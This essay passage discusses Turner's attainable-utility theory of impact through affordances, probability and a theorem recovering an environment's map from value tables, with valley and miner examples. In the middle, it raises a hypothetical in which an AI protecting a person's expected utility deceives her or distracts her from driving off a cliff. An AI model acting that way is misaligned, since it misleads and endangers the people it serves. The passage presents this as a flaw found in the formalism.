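Turner also considers people who read about physics and conclude that love can't exist because there are only particles. This crisis should make their sense of impact very uncertain if it comes from attainable utility, since they no longer know whether anything is worth attaining, but shouldn't affect it if it comes from a fixed description of the world. Turner recalls being unsure what was a big deal during his own crisis, and says that his sense of impact returned to normal afterwards.

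This is one person's memory, and distress could disturb anyone's sense of what matters. Sotala also doubts that most such crises affect people's core values, which he suspects are feelings, such as feeling loved or safe, that the mind computes from patterns in experience. Even if Turner is right about the crisis, it only connects impact to what people value and leaves open whether impact also depends on what they can do.

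His final argument is that we want to preserve objects, or our access to certain states, because of what they mean to us, while being able to get what we want needs no further justification. He also considers measuring our ability to reach different states, weighted by how much we care about each, but he calls this a roundabout way of measuring attainable utility.

That may be correct about why things matter, but it doesn't make attainable utility easier to measure. A reader, riceissa, pointed out that a change of state seems easier to calculate, because an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to work out its impact on people. Turner again replied that his theory was about people's reactions, not about what to build.

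### Size and importance

Part of the disagreement is about the word "impact", which can mean the size of a change or its importance. Turner distinguishes how different the world is from how big a deal the difference is, and his definition covers only the second.

Slider, the reader who proposed the example of the taxi driver with no preference among destinations, used "impact" in another sense. In the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, Slider used it to mean a change in someone's life that need not make it better or worse, and said that news can be bad without being impactful, or impactful without being good. Turner accepted that one could study how much plans change, but said this wasn't the focus of his sequence.

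Suppose trips to the airport and the harbour are worth the same to the driver. The passenger's announcement changes the driver's best policy but not its value. Slider focuses on the change in policy, and Turner on the change in value. Neither measures physical change, since the announcement has very little physical effect. Both also depend on the driver, because the address would hardly alter the plans of someone already going there.

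Using different words doesn't resolve the example of the distant planet whose joy and suffering cancel out. The reader who proposed it thought that the feeling that something is a big deal is a proxy for how much it affects our values and our ability to achieve them, and that a contrived example can trigger the feeling without any such effect. If so, Turner has identified what the feeling usually, but not always, tracks.

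Another possible explanation, which neither of them gave, is that a person who values joy and also wants suffering to end reacts to each change separately. Suppose the joy on the planet is worth 1,000 to us and the suffering −1,000. The planet's destruction then has a total impact of 0, but it is a loss of 1,000 to someone who values only joy and a gain of 1,000 to someone who cares only about ending suffering. Adding the sizes of the two changes, as AUP does with auxiliary goals, gives 2,000.

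Turner admits that his claim is tautological, which limits what these examples can prove. If "impact" means a change in an agent's attainable utility, then impact depends on an agent by definition, and no story about stars could support or refute that. The stories can only test whether people's sense of importance follows attainable utility. The landslide is worth 90 to one miner and nothing to the other because of the rock and their tools, which the definition doesn't specify.

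### Three claims about the landslide

A surveyor can measure the physical change without naming an agent. A report that 5,000 tonnes of rock slid 40 metres would be just as accurate if the valley were empty. But comparing the landslide with other events requires choosing a measure. If the bridge weighs 5 tonnes, the landslide moved 1,000 times as much mass as the bridge's collapse, but the collapse destroyed one man-made object and the landslide destroyed none.

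The change in a named agent's attainable utility is also a fact. The Walker can agree that the landslide's impact on the Driller was +90, and would be wrong to say it was +50. The fact is relational because it depends on both the valley and the Driller, just as whether a key fits depends on both the key and the lock.

There may be no fact about how well an agent can achieve its goal if the goal doesn't refer to anything real. John Wentworth pointed out that an agent's utility depends on things in its model of the world, and some of these may not exist. Suppose a woman wants ghosts to be happy. We can't measure the ghosts' actual happiness, because ghosts don't exist. We could measure how happy she would expect them to be if she followed her best plan, but an AI that tried to preserve that expectation would have a reason to deceive her.

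TurnTrout agreed and raised a related problem. If a woman is about to drive off a cliff, noticing the danger would lower her estimate of what she can attain, so an AI protecting that estimate might distract her from the danger. He said the formalism was not yet good enough to use as an AI's explicit objective.

No formula can calculate impact from only the valley's states before and after the landslide, because it would have to give 0 for the Walker and 90 for the Driller from the same input. An average over agents still depends on which agents we include. It is 45 for one Walker and one Driller, but 9 for nine Walkers and one Driller.

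We can, however, state the impact on every possible agent at once:

$$A\mapsto V(A,s')-V(A,s)$$

This rule assigns each agent $A$ its own impact. It applies to the landslide even if no miner ever enters the valley, because it describes how the landslide would change the attainable utility of any miner who was there. In this sense impact is a property of the event, but that property is a set of numbers, one for each kind of agent.

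### Poisonous, climbable and minable

Many familiar properties have this form. An amount of chocolate that is harmless to a person can poison a dog. Chocolate has no single level of toxicity for all animals, but its toxicity to a given animal is still a matter of fact.

The psychologist James J. Gibson based a theory of perception on properties of this kind. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, he coined the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A surface supports an animal if it is level, flat, large and rigid enough. A physicist can measure these properties in standard units, but whether they are sufficient depends on the animal's size and weight, so the surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a deer.

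A comfortable seat is about knee-high, so its usefulness also depends on the height of the person sitting. Suppose a flood leaves 20 centimetres of silt around a ledge that was 45 centimetres high. The ledge is now 25 centimetres high, so a small child can now sit on it comfortably but an adult no longer can.

Gibson wrote that an affordance is "neither an objective property nor a subjective property", or that it is both if you like. He didn't mean that it exists only in the mind. In experiments he describes, researchers extended a strong sheet of glass over a drop, and many crawling infants patted the glass but wouldn't go out onto it. The glass could support them, whether or not they perceived this.

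*To see things is to perceive what they afford*, an article on Gibson's concept, separates the properties of a thing from what those properties enable an animal to do. The vein's composition and position are properties of the rock, while the chance to take out ore is what the rock affords the Driller.

Researchers disagree about what kind of property an affordance is. Michael Turvey and colleagues proposed in 1981 that it is a disposition, a tendency that appears only under certain conditions, as fragile glass breaks when something hits it. They paired each disposition of an object with one of an animal, such as a stair's being climbable with an animal's ability to climb. Others, including Anthony Chemero and Thomas Stoffregen, describe affordances as relations between animals and their environments.

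The exposed vein can be minable in an empty valley if being minable is a disposition, but not if it is a relation, which requires a miner as well as a vein. The impact on the Driller is +90 on either view. When the Walker learns to drill, its relation to the vein changes although the rock stays the same.

Attainable utility, unlike an affordance, depends on what the agent wants. The psychologist Kurt Koffka had argued that a postbox attracts someone only when they have a letter to post. Gibson replied that it always affords posting letters, whatever anyone needs at the time. But if the Driller stopped caring about ore, the vein would no longer be worth anything to it, even though it could still cut the rock.

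Affordances are therefore closer to the set of policies open to an agent than to the value of the best one. Gibson also described an animal's niche, or way of living in its environment, as a set of affordances. A niche in this sense resembles the AU landscape, which covers how well an agent could achieve each goal it might have.

### "Subjectively objective"

Turner says impact is "subjectively objective" because probability is. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and covers it. A person who hasn't looked should give heads a probability of 1/2, while someone who has seen heads should give it 1. The coin has already landed, so the 1/2 describes the first person's knowledge and not the coin. Treating it as a property of the coin would be the mind projection fallacy, in which people mistake a feature of their own thinking for a feature of the world.

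The probability isn't a matter of taste, though. Someone who knows only that the coin is fair would be wrong to give heads a probability of 0.9. Similarly, an agent's goal, abilities and beliefs determine the size of an impact on that agent, and anyone who knows them can calculate it.

Probability explains only the part of impact that depends on beliefs. The landslide affects the Walker and the Driller differently even though both know the valley well and their example involves no chance. More information about the valley wouldn't remove the difference. "Relational" describes the effect of capability more clearly than "subjective" does.

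In *Value Impact*, another essay in Turner's sequence, "objective" means only that an impact doesn't depend on the agent's values.

### Recovering an environment from attainable utilities

Attainable utilities belong to agents, but they can contain a great deal of information about the world, as Turner proved in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. His theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, where each action has one certain result. Suppose we know an agent's attainable utility in every state for each possible reward function, and which reward function produced which values. We can then work out the discount factor and every move between states. We can also do the reverse and recover the AU landscape from the environment's dynamics.

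The proof needs only one goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for every step spent in that state and 0 for every step elsewhere. In the valley, for example, the three states could be the road, the near bank and the far bank. The bridge has fallen, but the Driller can ford the river in one step. At each step it can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring place. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Driller's goal | Starting at the road | Starting at the near bank | Starting at the far bank |
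|---|---|---|---|
| Be at the road | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Be at the near bank | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Be at the far bank | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

These values follow from the map. A Driller already at its goal can stay there, which is worth 10. If it starts one step away, the reward begins a step later and is worth $0.9\times10=9$. From two steps away it is worth 8.1.

Now suppose we have the table but no map. We can recover the moves to the far bank from the bottom row:

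1. The largest value is 10, at the far bank itself. The largest value anywhere else is 9, which must belong to a place one step away. The discount factor is therefore $9/10=0.9$.
2. Staying in one place forever is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$, so the Driller must be able to stay at the far bank. If it had to leave and come back every second step, the value would be only $1/(1-0.81)\approx5.3$.
3. The near bank has a value of 9, so the Driller can move from there to the far bank in one step. The road has a value of 8.1, so there is no direct move from the road.

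Doing the same with the other rows completes the map. Nine numbers are enough to recover every move in this small valley.

The theorem depends on knowing which rewards produced the values. Without that knowledge, more than one environment may fit them. The thesis gives an example with a discount factor of 0.5, in which optimal values of 1.5, 1 and 1.4 fit two different environments.

The theorem can also fail if actions have uncertain results. Suppose an agent can choose to land on either of two islands, or board a raft that drifts to one of them at random. Boarding the raft is never better than going straight to the better island, so removing the raft wouldn't change any attainable utility, and we couldn't infer from those utilities that it exists.

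### Two maps of one valley

The Walker has no truck, so it can't cross the river without the bridge. Its attainable utilities for the same three goals are different:

| Walker's goal | Starting at the road | Starting at the near bank | Starting at the far bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be at the road | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Be at the near bank | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Be at the far bank | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The map we recover from this table has no route across the river, but the Driller's map does, even though both miners are in the same valley. The theorem holds for each of them because the "environment" in the model already includes what the agent's actions can do, so each map shows the valley as that miner can use it.

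We also can't tell from the Driller's table whether the bridge is standing. If crossing the bridge takes one step, like fording, all nine values are the same before and after the collapse. This is consistent with the theorem, under which an environment can be recovered only up to the names of its states and actions and any duplicate actions. Crossing the bridge was a duplicate action for the Driller, who could make the same move by fording. The bridge was the Walker's only way across, so its collapse reduces four of the Walker's nine values to 0.

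We could include the bridge's condition in our description of each state. The agent's possible goals would then include keeping the bridge standing, and the Driller's values for those goals would show whether it had fallen. But they would show this only because we had already chosen to distinguish a standing bridge from a fallen one.

We can learn from comparing the miners' tables that there is a way across the river and that the Walker can't use it. Neither table includes the bridge's weight, which a surveyor could have measured without knowing anything about the miners.
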